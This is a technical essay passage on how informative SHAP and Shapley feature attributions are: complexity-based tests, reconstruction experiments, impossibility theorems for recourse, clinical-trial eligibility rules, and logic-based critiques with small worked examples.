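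The setting of Models A and B, with its four equally likely inputs, is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose the reader knows only that outputs lie between −1 and 1, and that the output for (1, 1) is 1. The other three outputs could be anything in that range. Take $n = 1$, so there is one random case and one coin flip. If the case is (1, 1), every candidate outputs 1, and the flip makes the result 1 or −1, which averages 0. For each of the other three inputs, some candidate's output equals the label, whether that is 1 or −1, so the result is 1. The complexity of $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ is (0 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.75.

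With the scores of 0.25 and 0.25 added, the Shapley formula requires (1, 0) and (0, 1) to have the same output, $t$, and (0, 0) to have the output $1 - 2t$. Model A has $t = 0$ and Model B has $t = 0.5$, but any value from 0 to 1 is possible. The output for (0, 0) can still be anything from −1 to 1, but the outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1) can no longer be negative. For each of those two inputs, the best result for a label of −1 is now 0, so the average over the two labels is 0.5. The complexity of $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ is (0 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1) / 4 = 0.5. The scores are informative, even though they can't distinguish Model A from Model B.

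### More unknowns than scores

That example left one number, $t$, undetermined because it had three unknowns and only two scores. With $d$ features, the Shapley formula uses $2^d$ values $v(S)$. The value of the full set is the prediction, which the applicant knows, so $2^d - 1$ values remain unknown. Each score gives one linear equation in these values. With ten features, the scores therefore give 10 equations for 1,023 unknowns.

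The scores can still be informative despite this shortage, since two equations for three unknowns lowered the complexity from 0.75 to 0.5. Even knowing all 1,023 values might not settle how the model treats another applicant, because most of them are averages over many inputs. How much the scores reveal about other cases depends on how much the models in the class can vary while keeping those averages the same.

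### Models on a known grid

Günther and colleagues' first result for SHAP covers a larger version of the four-input example. They divide the range of each of $d$ features into $k$ intervals, which gives $k^d$ cells, and consider all models with a constant output in each cell. The reader knows where the cells are but not their outputs. Marginal SHAP scores are informative for this class of models.

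The proof uses efficiency, the property that the scores sum to the prediction minus the baseline. The baseline is the model's average output, so every model in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ has the same average output. Suppose the random cases land in every cell except the one containing $x_0$, and cases in the same cell get the same label. Exactly one model in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ matches all the labels, and the labels determine its average output. For some labels, this average differs from the baseline, so the matching model is not in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$. Since such draws can happen, $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ fits coin flips less well overall than $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$.

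The argument needs at least $k^d - 1$ random cases. With ten features and ten intervals each, that is almost ten billion. It also uses only the sum of the scores and ignores how SHAP divides that sum. A bank that told applicants their own prediction and the average prediction, with no scores at all, would pass the test in the same way. (In the four-input example the division does help. The baseline alone would have left the complexity for $n = 1$ at 0.75.)

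### Data on a thin line

The grid result assumes that cases can occur in every cell. Günther and colleagues show what happens when some cells must be empty, using two features that always have equal values, such as the same debt reported by two agencies. Every real case then lies on the diagonal of a square.

Marginal SHAP fills in each debt without regard to the other, so it runs the model on combinations such as 2,000 from one agency and 9,000 from the other. The scores for $x_0$ depend on the cells in its row and column of the grid. All of these except its own cell lie off the diagonal, where no applicant ever falls. Changing the model's outputs in those cells can therefore change the scores without changing the prediction for any real applicant.

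The proof works in the opposite direction. It takes any model with the right prediction for $x_0$ and replaces its outputs in those empty cells with outputs that produce the right scores. The new model treats all real applicants exactly as the old one did. $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ therefore fits coin flips on real cases as well as $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ does, and the scores are uninformative. (Günther and colleagues consider only models with an average output of zero, so the baseline reveals nothing new.)

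Conditional SHAP avoids impossible combinations of feature values, but it would not help here. Each debt figure determines the other, so whichever is added first gets all the credit. Averaged over both orders, each gets half, no matter how the model uses them.

### Trees of unlimited depth

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one feature, such as whether income exceeds 30,000. Each route ends in a leaf, and all cases that reach the same leaf get the same output. Günther and colleagues prove that if trees can have any depth, SHAP scores are uninformative for every tree, every case and every $n$.

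The proof starts from the fact that SHAP scores depend only on the baseline and on the model's outputs for points that match $x_0$ exactly in at least one feature. This is because SHAP computes every value $v(S)$ other than the baseline by holding at least one feature at its value in $x_0$. If the features are continuous, a randomly drawn case doesn't match $x_0$ exactly in any feature, so its output affects the scores only as a tiny part of the baseline.

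A tree with the right prediction and scores for $x_0$ can be changed at 1,000 other applicants without altering either. Around each applicant, we draw a box small enough to exclude every point that matches $x_0$ in at least one feature, then set the output inside it to 1 or −1 by coin flip. These changes can affect only the baseline. If each box holds a millionth of the population, the boxes together hold a thousandth. No output can change by more than 2, so the baseline moves by at most 0.002. An opposite change averaging at most 0.02 over another tenth of the population restores it.

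The new tree gives $x_0$ the same prediction and scores, but gives the other 1,000 applicants arbitrary outputs. The same construction works for any number of applicants, so $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ can match any sequence of coin flips. Its complexity is therefore 1, the maximum, and the complexity of $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ cannot be higher. The proof already assumes exact scores and an honest bank, so improving either would not change the result.

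It also assumes continuous features, but real tables often include discrete ones. When age is recorded in whole years, for example, many applicants share the same age, and changing the model's outputs for them would affect the value of the set that contains only age. Adjusting other outputs for people of that age could probably cancel the effect, as long as other features are continuous. But if every feature has only a few possible values, the inputs form a finite grid, and the scores are informative again.

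### Trees with a depth limit

The construction needs many leaves, because enclosing one applicant in a box can take up to twenty questions when there are ten features. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves, so a tree of depth three has at most eight. Günther and colleagues prove that limiting the depth makes SHAP scores informative once $n$ is large enough.

Suppose the scores imply a baseline of zero or less. The proof places the random cases close to $x_0$ and labels them so that a tree needs all its leaves to fit them. The tree then has no splits left for the rest of the population, so those cases must get the same outputs as the ones at the edge of the cluster. If the edge cases have suitable labels, most of the population gets an output of 1, and the tree's average output is above zero. That contradicts the baseline, so the tree can be in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ but not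 in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$. The same argument with the signs reversed covers a positive baseline.

This proof, too, uses only the sum of the scores, and it works for any finite limit on depth. SHAP scores therefore count as informative even about trees of depth up to 50, which can have more than a quadrillion leaves. Every trained tree has a finite depth, so the scores count as informative for any applicant who knows some limit on it, however high. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they test whether an explanation carries information without measuring how much. The "simple functions" of their title can therefore include models that no person could follow, about which the scores may reveal almost nothing.

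### Exact scores that count as uninformative

Marginal SHAP recovers the curves of an additive model exactly, which makes additive models a harder test for the definition. Günther and colleagues prove that the scores are still uninformative if each curve can be a tree of unlimited depth.

The proof changes a single curve, such as the one for income. It leaves the curve's height unchanged at the applicant's income. It sets the height at the incomes of the $n$ random applicants so that their predictions match the coin flips, and it adjusts the rest of the curve slightly to restore the average. All her scores stay the same. If her income of 31,250 has a score of 0.1, then it accounts for 0.1 of the difference between her prediction and the baseline. But the curve could drop sharply at 31,300, so the score can't be used to predict the effect of a small pay rise.

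If she knows the model is additive and only wants to know how her prediction breaks down, the scores answer her question completely. Günther and colleagues write that unless the developer vouches for simplicity or stability, "one cannot deduce any tangible information" from explanations like these. That is too strong, because she can deduce how far each feature's curve is above or below its average at her own values. Their criterion measures what she can infer about other cases, not whether the scores are true.

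By that standard, nearly all evidence about individual cases would fail. If the bank published its exact outputs for a million applicants, a tree of unlimited depth could match all of them and still give the next applicant any output, so the complexity would remain 1. The result for additive models is therefore due less to SHAP than to the class of models, which is too large for anyone to learn from isolated cases. Günther and colleagues partly agree, since they blame the project of explaining arbitrarily complex functions one point at a time more than any particular method.

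They also note that their negative results extend to any number of explanations. An outsider who reconstructs a secret additive model's curves from many people's scores is therefore assuming that the curves don't jump around between the observed values. Explanations that cover a whole region don't require this assumption. A rule without exceptions, such as "everyone under 25 with no savings is refused", is informative even for trees of unlimited depth, because it rules out every tree that approves anyone in that group.

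Günther and colleagues anticipate the objection that a local explanation need only concern one decision. They reply that SHAP runs the model on other inputs, so the scores must also restrict how the model can behave on those inputs, and that explanations are hard to judge one at a time. This reply is a good reason to apply their criterion to an audit, where the aim is to learn how a model treats people in general. It doesn't show that a correct breakdown of one prediction is worthless.

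### Disclosing simplicity or stability

Günther and colleagues propose giving the applicant more than the scores. The bank could disclose a constraint that keeps the model simple, such as a limit on its depth. Or it could guarantee that the explanation is stable near her case by stating a radius $r$ and a rate $\delta$ such that, for any two cases within distance $r$ of hers, the explanations differ by at most $\delta$ times the distance between those cases. Their theorem about this guarantee covers gradients, which are the slopes of the output with respect to each feature, but not SHAP. They prove that for smooth models with a known limit on their slopes, a gradient is uninformative alone but becomes informative with the guarantee.

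In a follow-up paper, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) derive guarantees for SHAP as well. Because of efficiency, stable scores limit how much predictions can vary. If there are ten features, and each score stays within 0.01 of the applicant's own throughout some region, then every prediction in the region is within 0.1 of hers. This rules out all models whose predictions in that region differ from hers by more than 0.1. But much of the new information comes from the guarantee, since the bank could have promised the same limit on its predictions without mentioning SHAP.

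The cards in the title state such guarantees in plain language. One example uses a decision tree trained on German credit data. The card gives a refused applicant a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would reverse the decision: open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that this advice holds as long as she doesn't open a checking account, but that changing jobs could alter the outcome. She could not have worked out these limits from the advice alone. Günther and colleagues give another example, a random forest in which working more hours reverses a decision, but working more than a certain number restores the original one.

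### Rebuilding predictions from SHAP scores

Rademacher complexity depends on which models remain possible, not on how likely each one is. A tree with a thousand tiny boxes counts as much as one that training would plausibly produce. The theorems therefore leave open how much SHAP scores reveal about the models people actually train. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) provide some evidence in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, where they try to rebuild models' predictions from explanations of them.

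For SHAP, the method computes scores for many training cases. For each feature, it sorts the cases by the feature's value into twenty groups of roughly equal size, averages the scores in each group and joins the averages with straight lines to form a curve. To predict a new case, it adds a constant to the heights of the curves at that case's feature values. It fits no weights, so the result depends on the scores and not on a flexible model trained on top of them.

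They did this for 13 real datasets and 9 synthetic designs. On each, they trained random forests, gradient boosting (both built from many decision trees), neural networks and support vector machines, and repeated this on 20 random splits of the data. They also built predictors from partial dependence plots, accumulated local effects (ALE) and LIME. Partial dependence plots show the average prediction as one feature changes while the others keep their values in the data. ALE adds up the changes in the prediction over small steps in a feature. LIME fits a simple model to the complex one around each case.

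The table gives $R^2$ on new cases from the real datasets, averaged over all four kinds of model. A value of 1 means the rebuilt predictions match the model's own perfectly, 0 means they are as accurate as always guessing the average, and a negative value means they are less accurate than that.

| Method | As built | With fitted weights | With each curve's values shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 | −0.416 |
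| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 | −0.741 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 | −0.654 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | −0.218 |

The SHAP curves reproduced about 80 per cent of the variation in the models' predictions. Shuffling each curve's values destroyed this match, so it depends on which feature values go with which scores. But a method without SHAP did nearly as well. Selbæk and Hammer also grouped the models' predictions by feature value, drew curves through the group averages and fitted weights to those curves. This gave 0.781, compared with 0.823 for SHAP. SHAP's advantage is statistically reliable but small.

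The procedure cannot recover interactions, as Model A shows. Cases with $x_1 = 1$ have scores of 0.25 and −0.25, which average 0, and so do cases with $x_1 = 0$. The curves for both features are therefore flat, so the rebuilt model always predicts 0.5 and $R^2$ is 0. For Model B, the same steps reproduce every output exactly. A high $R^2$ therefore means both that the scores were good and that the model was mostly additive, at least over the data.

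Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, the sum of a model's partial dependence curves is its best additive approximation. SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence on all five synthetic designs with independent features, by 0.005 on average. It did better than partial dependence on 12 of the 13 real datasets, where features are correlated.

They then tested how well the rebuilt models predicted real outcomes, using the AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Averaged over datasets and the four kinds of model, the AUC was 0.917 for the original models, 0.900 for an additive model fitted directly to the data, 0.895 for the SHAP-based predictor, and 0.883 for a linear model.

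Selbæk and Hammer see these figures as some evidence against Rudin's advice to replace opaque models with interpretable ones, since one can keep the more accurate model and still convey most of what an additive model would have shown. They accept that the figures don't settle the matter, which also depends on whether people can audit and contest decisions. The figures can equally support Rudin's advice. The additive model's AUC was only 0.017 lower, and its curves are the whole model, whereas an opaque model still uses interactions that the SHAP curves leave out.

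The experiment is consistent with the theorems because Selbæk and Hammer pool the scores of many people, while the theorems concern what one person can infer from her own. An applicant with a single set of scores has one point on each curve and cannot draw the rest. Pooling alone isn't enough, because the negative results extend to any number of explanations. The rebuilt predictor works only if average scores change fairly gradually between one group of cases and the next. This condition held well enough for these models and datasets, which suggests that trained models are usually much less erratic than the trees in the proof. An engineer who can run SHAP on thousands of cases can repeat the test to check whether the condition holds for a particular model.

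Selbæk and Hammer removed one dataset because partial dependence failed so badly on one support vector machine trained on it that this result dominated the averages. They concede that this discards evidence of the failure their theory predicts for correlated features. The failure was milder in their synthetic data, where features had a correlation of 0.85. Partial dependence curves reproduced a random forest with an $R^2$ of 0.905 but a neural network with only 0.541. Partial dependence and marginal SHAP both run the model on combinations of features that hardly ever occur, and Selbæk and Hammer suggest, without having tested it, that the network gives wilder outputs for these.

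### Correlated features and the true ranking

Correlated features were a far bigger problem in a test described in *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post by Cickovic and Serafino on the Bank of England's staff blog. They generated data with 50,000 rows and 50 features, in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They trained four kinds of model on it, ranked the features with SHAP and three other methods, and compared each ranking with the true weights using rank correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement.

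Over 500 runs with independent features, agreement was close to 1 for all the methods. When the features were correlated, with a typical correlation of only about 0.2, median agreement usually fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and agreement was negative in some runs. Features among the three most important sometimes dropped out of the top ten, and features with little or no true weight took their place.

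These results don't show that SHAP misdescribed the models. Cickovic and Serafino compared the rankings with the process that generated the data, which a trained model may not have recovered. Loan amount and monthly repayment, their own example of correlated features, carry much of the same information, so a model could predict well by relying on either. If the loan amount mattered in that process but the model relied on the repayment instead, an accurate explanation of the model would rank the repayment first and score badly in this test. Selbæk and Hammer compared explanations with the model's own predictions, which is why SHAP could do well on correlated data in their study and badly in Cickovic and Serafino's.

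The poor agreement, whatever its source, matters to someone who wants to learn about borrowers and not just about the bank's model. Cickovic and Serafino suggest sorting correlated features into groups, such as credit behaviour or demographics, and reporting one result per group. That would avoid splitting the attribution between near-duplicate features, although they warn that choosing the groups can become a research task when many features are correlated.

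## Whether a score shows how the model responds to a change

Even with a perfect ranking of features, a loan applicant would not know what happens to her prediction if one of them changes. A positive SHAP score does not mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and a feature with a score of zero can still matter, even in a model with only one feature. Many people nevertheless infer the effect of a change from the sign of the score. *Dynamic Features Adaptation in Networking* (2025), for example, explains that "positive values increase the prediction, while negative values decrease it".

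Take the model $f(x) = 1 - |x|$. Its graph is a tent, with an output of 1 at $x = 0$ that falls in a straight line to 0 on either side. If the baseline population is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average output is 0.5. By efficiency, the only feature gets the whole difference between the prediction and the baseline:

$$\phi = (1 - |x|) - 0.5 = 0.5 - |x|$$

| $x$ | Output | Score | If $x$ rises slightly, the output |
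|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | rises |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | falls |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | falls |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 | falls |

When $x$ is 0.25, the score is positive, but raising $x$ to 0.35 lowers the output from 0.75 to 0.65. At 0.5 the score is zero, even though the output has a slope of −1 there. Correlated features, interactions and sampling error don't cause these mismatches, and a neural network needs only two units to compute the function.

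The sign can mislead in a linear model too. In the earlier credit model, each year in the current job adds 3 points and the average applicant has four years. Someone with two years gets a score of −6, but another year would still raise her prediction. Reversing the sign for anyone below the average fixes this. That doesn't work for the tent, where the inputs 0.25 and 0.75 are both above the average input and have the same slope but scores of opposite sign.

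### Reading the scores as a test

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for many classes of models, no rule for inferring from a score how the model responds to a change is reliable. The preprint appeared in December 2022 and the journal version in January 2024.

"Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" treats reading the scores as a hypothesis test, in which the reader uses them to choose between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near a particular case. One task concerns recourse, which is advice on what a person could change to get a different outcome. Here the reader must decide whether the model's output rises or falls as a feature increases. In the spurious-features task, the reader must decide whether the output changes at all with a feature, such as a watermark that an image model ought to ignore.

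Suppose the starting hypothesis is that the model is flat. The test's specificity is the probability that she keeps this hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that she rejects it when it is false. A perfect test has 1 for both. If she ignores the scores and rejects at random 30 per cent of the time, her sensitivity is 0.3 and her specificity is 0.7. Random guessing always gives two numbers that add up to 1, so a useful test needs a sum above 1. Because she doesn't know which model she is facing, each number is calculated for the model on which her test does worst.

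The main theorem states that no test based on the scores can beat guessing in this sense:

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete (also called efficient) and linear. Linear here means that in an additive model, a feature's score depends only on that feature's own curve. Marginal SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Conditional SHAP is generally not linear in this sense when features are correlated, so the theorem doesn't settle that case.

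### Bending the curve elsewhere

The proof uses models that have the same scores but respond differently to a change. For example, an applicant who earns 30,000 may want to know how the model treats incomes between 28,000 and 32,000. Three different curves for income can all pass through her prediction at 30,000, with one rising, one flat and one falling within that range.

For a model that uses only income, her score is the height of the curve at 30,000 minus its average height over the population. The average also depends on the curve outside the window, so we can bend each curve there until its average is 0.2 below her prediction. All three models then give her the same prediction and a score of 0.2. We could have chosen any other score. If we add identical curves for the other features, all three models give her the same full list of scores.

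Take any test, and let $p$ be the probability that it rejects "flat" when given that list. This probability is the same whether the list came from the flat model or the rising one. The test's specificity is therefore at most $1 - p$ and its sensitivity at most $p$, so their sum is at most 1.

The theorem's two assumptions make this construction possible. The baseline population must include cases outside the window, or bending the curve there would not change the average. The class of models must also include the bent curves. Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the class can represent functions made of straight segments (piecewise linear functions), as ordinary neural networks can.

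Conversely, the same construction can produce two models that are identical throughout the window but give the applicant scores of 0.2 and −5, because they differ for people whose incomes are far from the applicant's. Under Günther and colleagues' earlier test, scores are informative if they rule out enough models. Scores could pass that test without showing the direction of the response.

### How often the sign misleads

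One reply is that the theorem describes a worst case, since it proves only that some model in a rich class will mislead the reader. A bank that trains its model on real loans, and perhaps forces the output to rise with income, may never produce one of the awkward curves.

But the sign of a score can mislead often even when the model is a simple function. Suppose the model is equally likely to be $x$, $-x$, $|x|$ or $-|x|$, and that $x$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1.

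A reader who reverses the score's sign for below-average values is always right about the two straight models, but is wrong about the two bent ones whenever $x$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, which is half the time. Her error rate across the four models is therefore a quarter. Without the reversal it would be a half, the same as guessing at random.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether trained models behave this way. They repeatedly trained neural networks to high accuracy on real data, then computed SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores for various features. They compared the conclusions drawn from the scores with the networks' actual behaviour on the two tasks. The examples on their poster use a table of wine measurements for recourse and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, for spurious features. The tests based on SHAP and Integrated Gradients had sensitivities and specificities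 close to those of random guessing.

Plain accuracy can hide such a failure. If the output rises with a feature in 80 per cent of cases, someone who always answers "rises" is right 80 per cent of the time without looking at the scores. The poster reports that the tests did not beat guessing on accuracy either, after adjusting for this imbalance.

These results weaken the worst-case reply, at least for the networks in the study. The study did not train tree models, so the results don't settle how well the sign works for them. Bilodeau and colleagues present the results as curves of sensitivity against specificity, without a summary number, so it's hard to say how large an advantage over guessing they could have missed.

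The theorem doesn't cover gradients, because a model's slopes don't have to add up to the prediction minus the baseline. As Bilodeau and colleagues note, a gradient gives only very local information, but that can be enough to find a direction. If the model is a straight line throughout the applicant's window, its slope at her income gives the right direction everywhere in that window. Changing the model outside the window changes her SHAP score but not that slope. The gradient becomes unreliable when the model changes direction inside the window.

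A feature with a high SHAP ranking doesn't necessarily push the model's output in a consistent direction either. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) describes an experiment on artificial data with two features that had a steady upward or downward effect and several that did not, including one with a symmetric effect like the tent's. In each of 100 repetitions, the experimenters picked the features with the largest average absolute SHAP scores and used them to fit a linear regression to the model's output. The regression always recovered the direction of the two steady features, but it found no clear direction for many of the other high-ranking features.

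### Distance from the baseline

Defenders of SHAP can also reply that it was never meant to predict the effect of a change. Lundberg and Lee wrote that the scores explain how to get from the base value to the current output. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026), which proposes a method for explaining the move from one input to another, also describes SHAP as explaining a prediction relative to a background distribution. On this reading, the tent's score of 0.25 at $x = 0.25$ is correct, because the output there is 0.25 above average. "Positive values increase the prediction" is then true in the sense that learning the feature's value raises the expected output.

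This is a good defence of the formula, but it concedes that the score doesn't answer an applicant who asks what to change. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) shows that changing only the scale of the output can reverse a Shapley score's sign while the direction of the model's response stays the same. Many classifiers add up their evidence as log-odds, which can be any number, and then convert the total to a probability between 0 and 1. A higher total always means a higher probability, so the model responds in the same direction on both scales, even though the sign of the Shapley score may differ.

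Suppose the log-odds are $2 + x$, and $x$ is −2 or 2 with equal probability in the baseline population. For a new case with $x = -0.5$, the log-odds are 1.5 and the baseline average is 2, so the SHAP score for $x$ is −0.5. On the probability scale, the case's output is about 0.82 and the average is about 0.74, so the score is about 0.08. Raising $x$ would raise both the log-odds and the probability, even though the two scores have opposite signs.

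Scores for many cases can show how the model responds to a change in a feature, even though a single score cannot. For the tent function, the scores plotted against $x$ form the same tent, lowered by 0.5, because marginal SHAP recovers the curves of any additive model.

When features interact, even the plot can mislead. In their work on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues give an example in which the SHAP scores for age rise with age across the patients, suggesting that the predicted risk does too. But when they take one patient and increase only the age, the predicted risk falls. The plot doesn't isolate the effect of age because the patients in it also differ in their other features.

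### Advice on what to change

Recourse also requires a change that a refused applicant can make and that is large enough to reverse the decision. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) proposes scoring each feature by the chance that changing it alone, in ways possible for her, leads to the outcome she wants.

The paper compares these scores with standard explanations of a credit model. CreditUtilization, the share of available credit in use, appeared in 32.3 per cent of SHAP explanations but was responsive in only 10.7 per cent. An applicant given such an explanation could spend months paying down her cards and be refused again. Explanations restricted to responsive features tend to be shorter. On one set of home-loan data, people received an average of 2.3 reasons out of a possible four.

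*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) proves that no single attribution method can, for all models, give scores that always point in a useful direction and also change smoothly from one person to the next. This conflict arises even for quadratic functions.

Suppose the model is $f(x) = x^2$, and a person can change $x$ by at most 1 but needs the output to rise by at least 1. Someone at 0.5 must increase $x$, because moving to 1.5 raises the output from 0.25 to 2.25, while no permitted decrease raises it. By the same reasoning, someone at −0.5 must decrease $x$. A useful attribution is therefore positive at 0.5 and negative at −0.5. If it changes smoothly in between, it must equal zero at some point, and a person there gets no advice even though she could also reach her goal.

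SHAP scores change smoothly in this example, but they aren't useful. With a baseline spread evenly between −1 and 1, the score is $x^2 - 1/3$, which is about −0.08 for both people even though they need opposite advice. Linear models don't have this conflict between smoothness and usefulness, because the same direction of change helps everyone.

### A score of zero in clinical trials

Bilodeau and colleagues use a medical study to show what can follow from reading a zero score as "no effect". In that study, published in *Nature*, Liu and colleagues looked for ways to relax the eligibility rules for lung cancer drug trials. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Expands the Reach of Clinical Trials* (2021), they used the health records of 61,094 patients, found that several common exclusion rules had "minimal effect", and concluded that looser rules could double the number of eligible patients without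 adding risk.

Their program, Trial Pathfinder, gives Shapley values to eligibility rules instead of a model's inputs. The value of a set of rules is the hazard ratio among the patients who satisfy them, which is the death rate with the new drug divided by the death rate with the alternative. A ratio below 1 favours the new drug. *Evaluating the robustness of an AI pathfinder application on eligibility criteria*, which tests the method on blood cancer trials, gives the usual interpretation that a Shapley value close to zero suggests a rule has no significant effect on the ratio.

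A rule can have a Shapley value of zero even when dropping it would change the hazard ratio. Suppose the ratio is 0.6 with neither of two rules, 0.7 with either one alone, and 0.6 with both. Each rule raises the ratio by 0.1 if it is added first and lowers it by 0.1 if it is added second, so both have a Shapley value of zero. But if a trial uses both rules and drops one, its ratio worsens from 0.6 to 0.7. The Shapley value includes the effect of dropping a rule from the full set, but averages it with the rule's effects in all the smaller sets. With 29 rules, the effect of dropping one from the full set has a weight of only 1/29.

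The danger is real, but Liu and colleagues did not rely on the scores alone. *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design*, a review, reports that the relaxed rules lowered the ratio for survival by 0.05, so someone must have recomputed it for the enlarged group. Recomputing it answers the question directly, at least for the patients in the records.

Later uses of the method show why that step matters. The blood cancer test covered nine trials and two databases, and removed about two rules per trial. The ratio, this time for survival without the disease getting worse, changed by an average of 0.12 in one database and 0.20 in the other. In the first database, it moved in the new treatment's favour in all eight trials where rules were removed. But the databases did not always support the same decisions. One supported dropping the exclusion of patients with earlier heart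 problems, while results from the other were inconclusive.

In *Data-driven trial design*, Makgoeng, Gamalo and colleagues (2026) applied a version of the method to dupilumab, a drug for asthma and the lung disease COPD. They kept only the rules with negative Shapley values, which left 9 of 29 for COPD and 10 of 21 for asthma. The number of eligible COPD patients in the records rose from 4,333 to 118,739. They write that the estimated effect changed by less than 10 per cent, but in their table the ratio of flare-ups falls from 0.48 to 0.43 for asthma and from 0.51 to 0.35 for COPD, a change of about 31 per cent. The first COPD estimate, however, was very uncertain.

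This procedure keeps the rules that make the drug look better on average, so one would expect the ratio to fall. These studies therefore don't isolate the effect of dropping a rule whose score is close to zero. They do show that removing a group of rules can change the estimate considerably, and that recomputing the estimate is the way to measure that change.

### Querying the model directly

Changing the feature and running the model again works for a prediction too. For the tent at $x = 0.25$, one extra run at 0.35 shows that the output falls. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that running the model repeatedly is enough to answer the spurious-features question almost perfectly if the model's slope has a known limit.

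Their test draws random values of the feature within the window, leaves the other features fixed, and reports a change if any output differs from the original. A flat model never sets it off, so the specificity is 1. If the output differs in a share $q$ of the window, the chance of catching this in $n$ runs is

$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - (1 - q)^n$$

The number of runs needed depends on how small $q$ can be. Suppose the window is 2 units wide, the slope is never steeper than 10, and we want to detect any change of at least 0.1. The output can't return from such a change to its original level in less than 0.01 units. In the worst case, the change occurs at the very end of the window, and the output differs only in the last 0.01 units, or 1/200 of the width. Detecting it with 99 per cent probability takes about 920 runs. If the slope could be as steep as 1,000, it would take about 92,000.

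Trying 200 values of one feature takes 200 runs, which is practical for a fast model, and SHAP estimates need many runs too. The number of runs grows quickly when several features may change together. Trying every combination of 200 values for two features takes 40,000 runs, and ten features would take about $10^{23}$. An analyst then has to choose which changes to test, such as those a borrower could make within a year.

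Often nobody knows the limit on an opaque model's slope, which can be a bigger obstacle. Without a known limit, the output could spike between two tested values, however many values give the same output. Tree models have no such limit because their output changes in sudden steps, but anyone with access to the trees can list the thresholds at which they split on the feature. The output is constant between neighbouring thresholds, so running the model once in each gap gives its complete response to that feature for that person.

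An applicant usually can't run the bank's model, so the bank has to test changed inputs for her or let her submit her own. Even then, she learns only how the model responds to a different income on the form, not how earning more would affect her ability to repay.

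## Misleading scores for models that are easy to read

The tent function fits on one line, yet the signs of its scores can still mislead a reader about direction, so opacity cannot be the cause. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) use cases like this to argue against SHAP in general. In that paper and several related ones, they and their colleagues present models small enough to print in full, compute the SHAP scores exactly, and find that the scores contradict what a reader can see in the model. They conclude that the score itself is at fault.

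### Sufficient sets

Their standard comes from logic. In a given case, a set of features is sufficient if holding them at their present values keeps the prediction the same, whatever values the other features take. The set is minimal if dropping any one feature makes it insufficient. Each minimal sufficient set can be written as a rule. Suppose a bank refuses everyone under 25 who has no savings, and neither fact alone guarantees a refusal. For a 19-year-old without savings, age and savings form a minimal sufficient set.

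Marques-Silva and Huang call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. They define relevance separately for each prediction, so the same feature can be relevant for one applicant and irrelevant for another.

The definition also bears on what could change the prediction. If changing certain features can alter the output, every sufficient set must contain at least one of them, because otherwise the output could change while the sufficient set stayed fixed. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) show in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* that a feature belongs to some minimal set of changes exactly when it is relevant. An applicant who wants to reverse a refusal without unnecessary changes can therefore ignore the irrelevant features.

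### A model with four rows

The clearest example appears in Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. The model has two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, so marginal and conditional SHAP agree. Its outputs are ordinary numbers. (Another of their examples has classes labelled 0, 1, 4 and 7, and an average of such labels means nothing if they are only names.)

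| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The case to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 1. The rule is easy to see. If $x_1$ is 1, the output is 1. $x_2$ affects the output only if $x_1$ is 0.

| Known features | Inputs still possible | Average output | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All four | 0.75 | No |
| $x_1$ | (1, 0), (1, 1) | 1 | Yes |
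| $x_2$ | (0, 1), (1, 1) | 1.25 | No |
| Both | (1, 1) | 1 | Yes |

The only minimal sufficient set consists of $x_1$ alone, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is irrelevant.

If $x_1$ comes first, it raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, and $x_2$ adds nothing. If $x_2$ comes first, it raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25, and $x_1$ lowers it to 1. Averaging over the two orders gives $x_1$ a SHAP score of (0.25 − 0.25)/2 = 0 and $x_2$ a score of (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25. SHAP therefore credits the whole difference from the baseline to $x_2$, even though $x_1$ guarantees the prediction whichever value $x_2$ takes.

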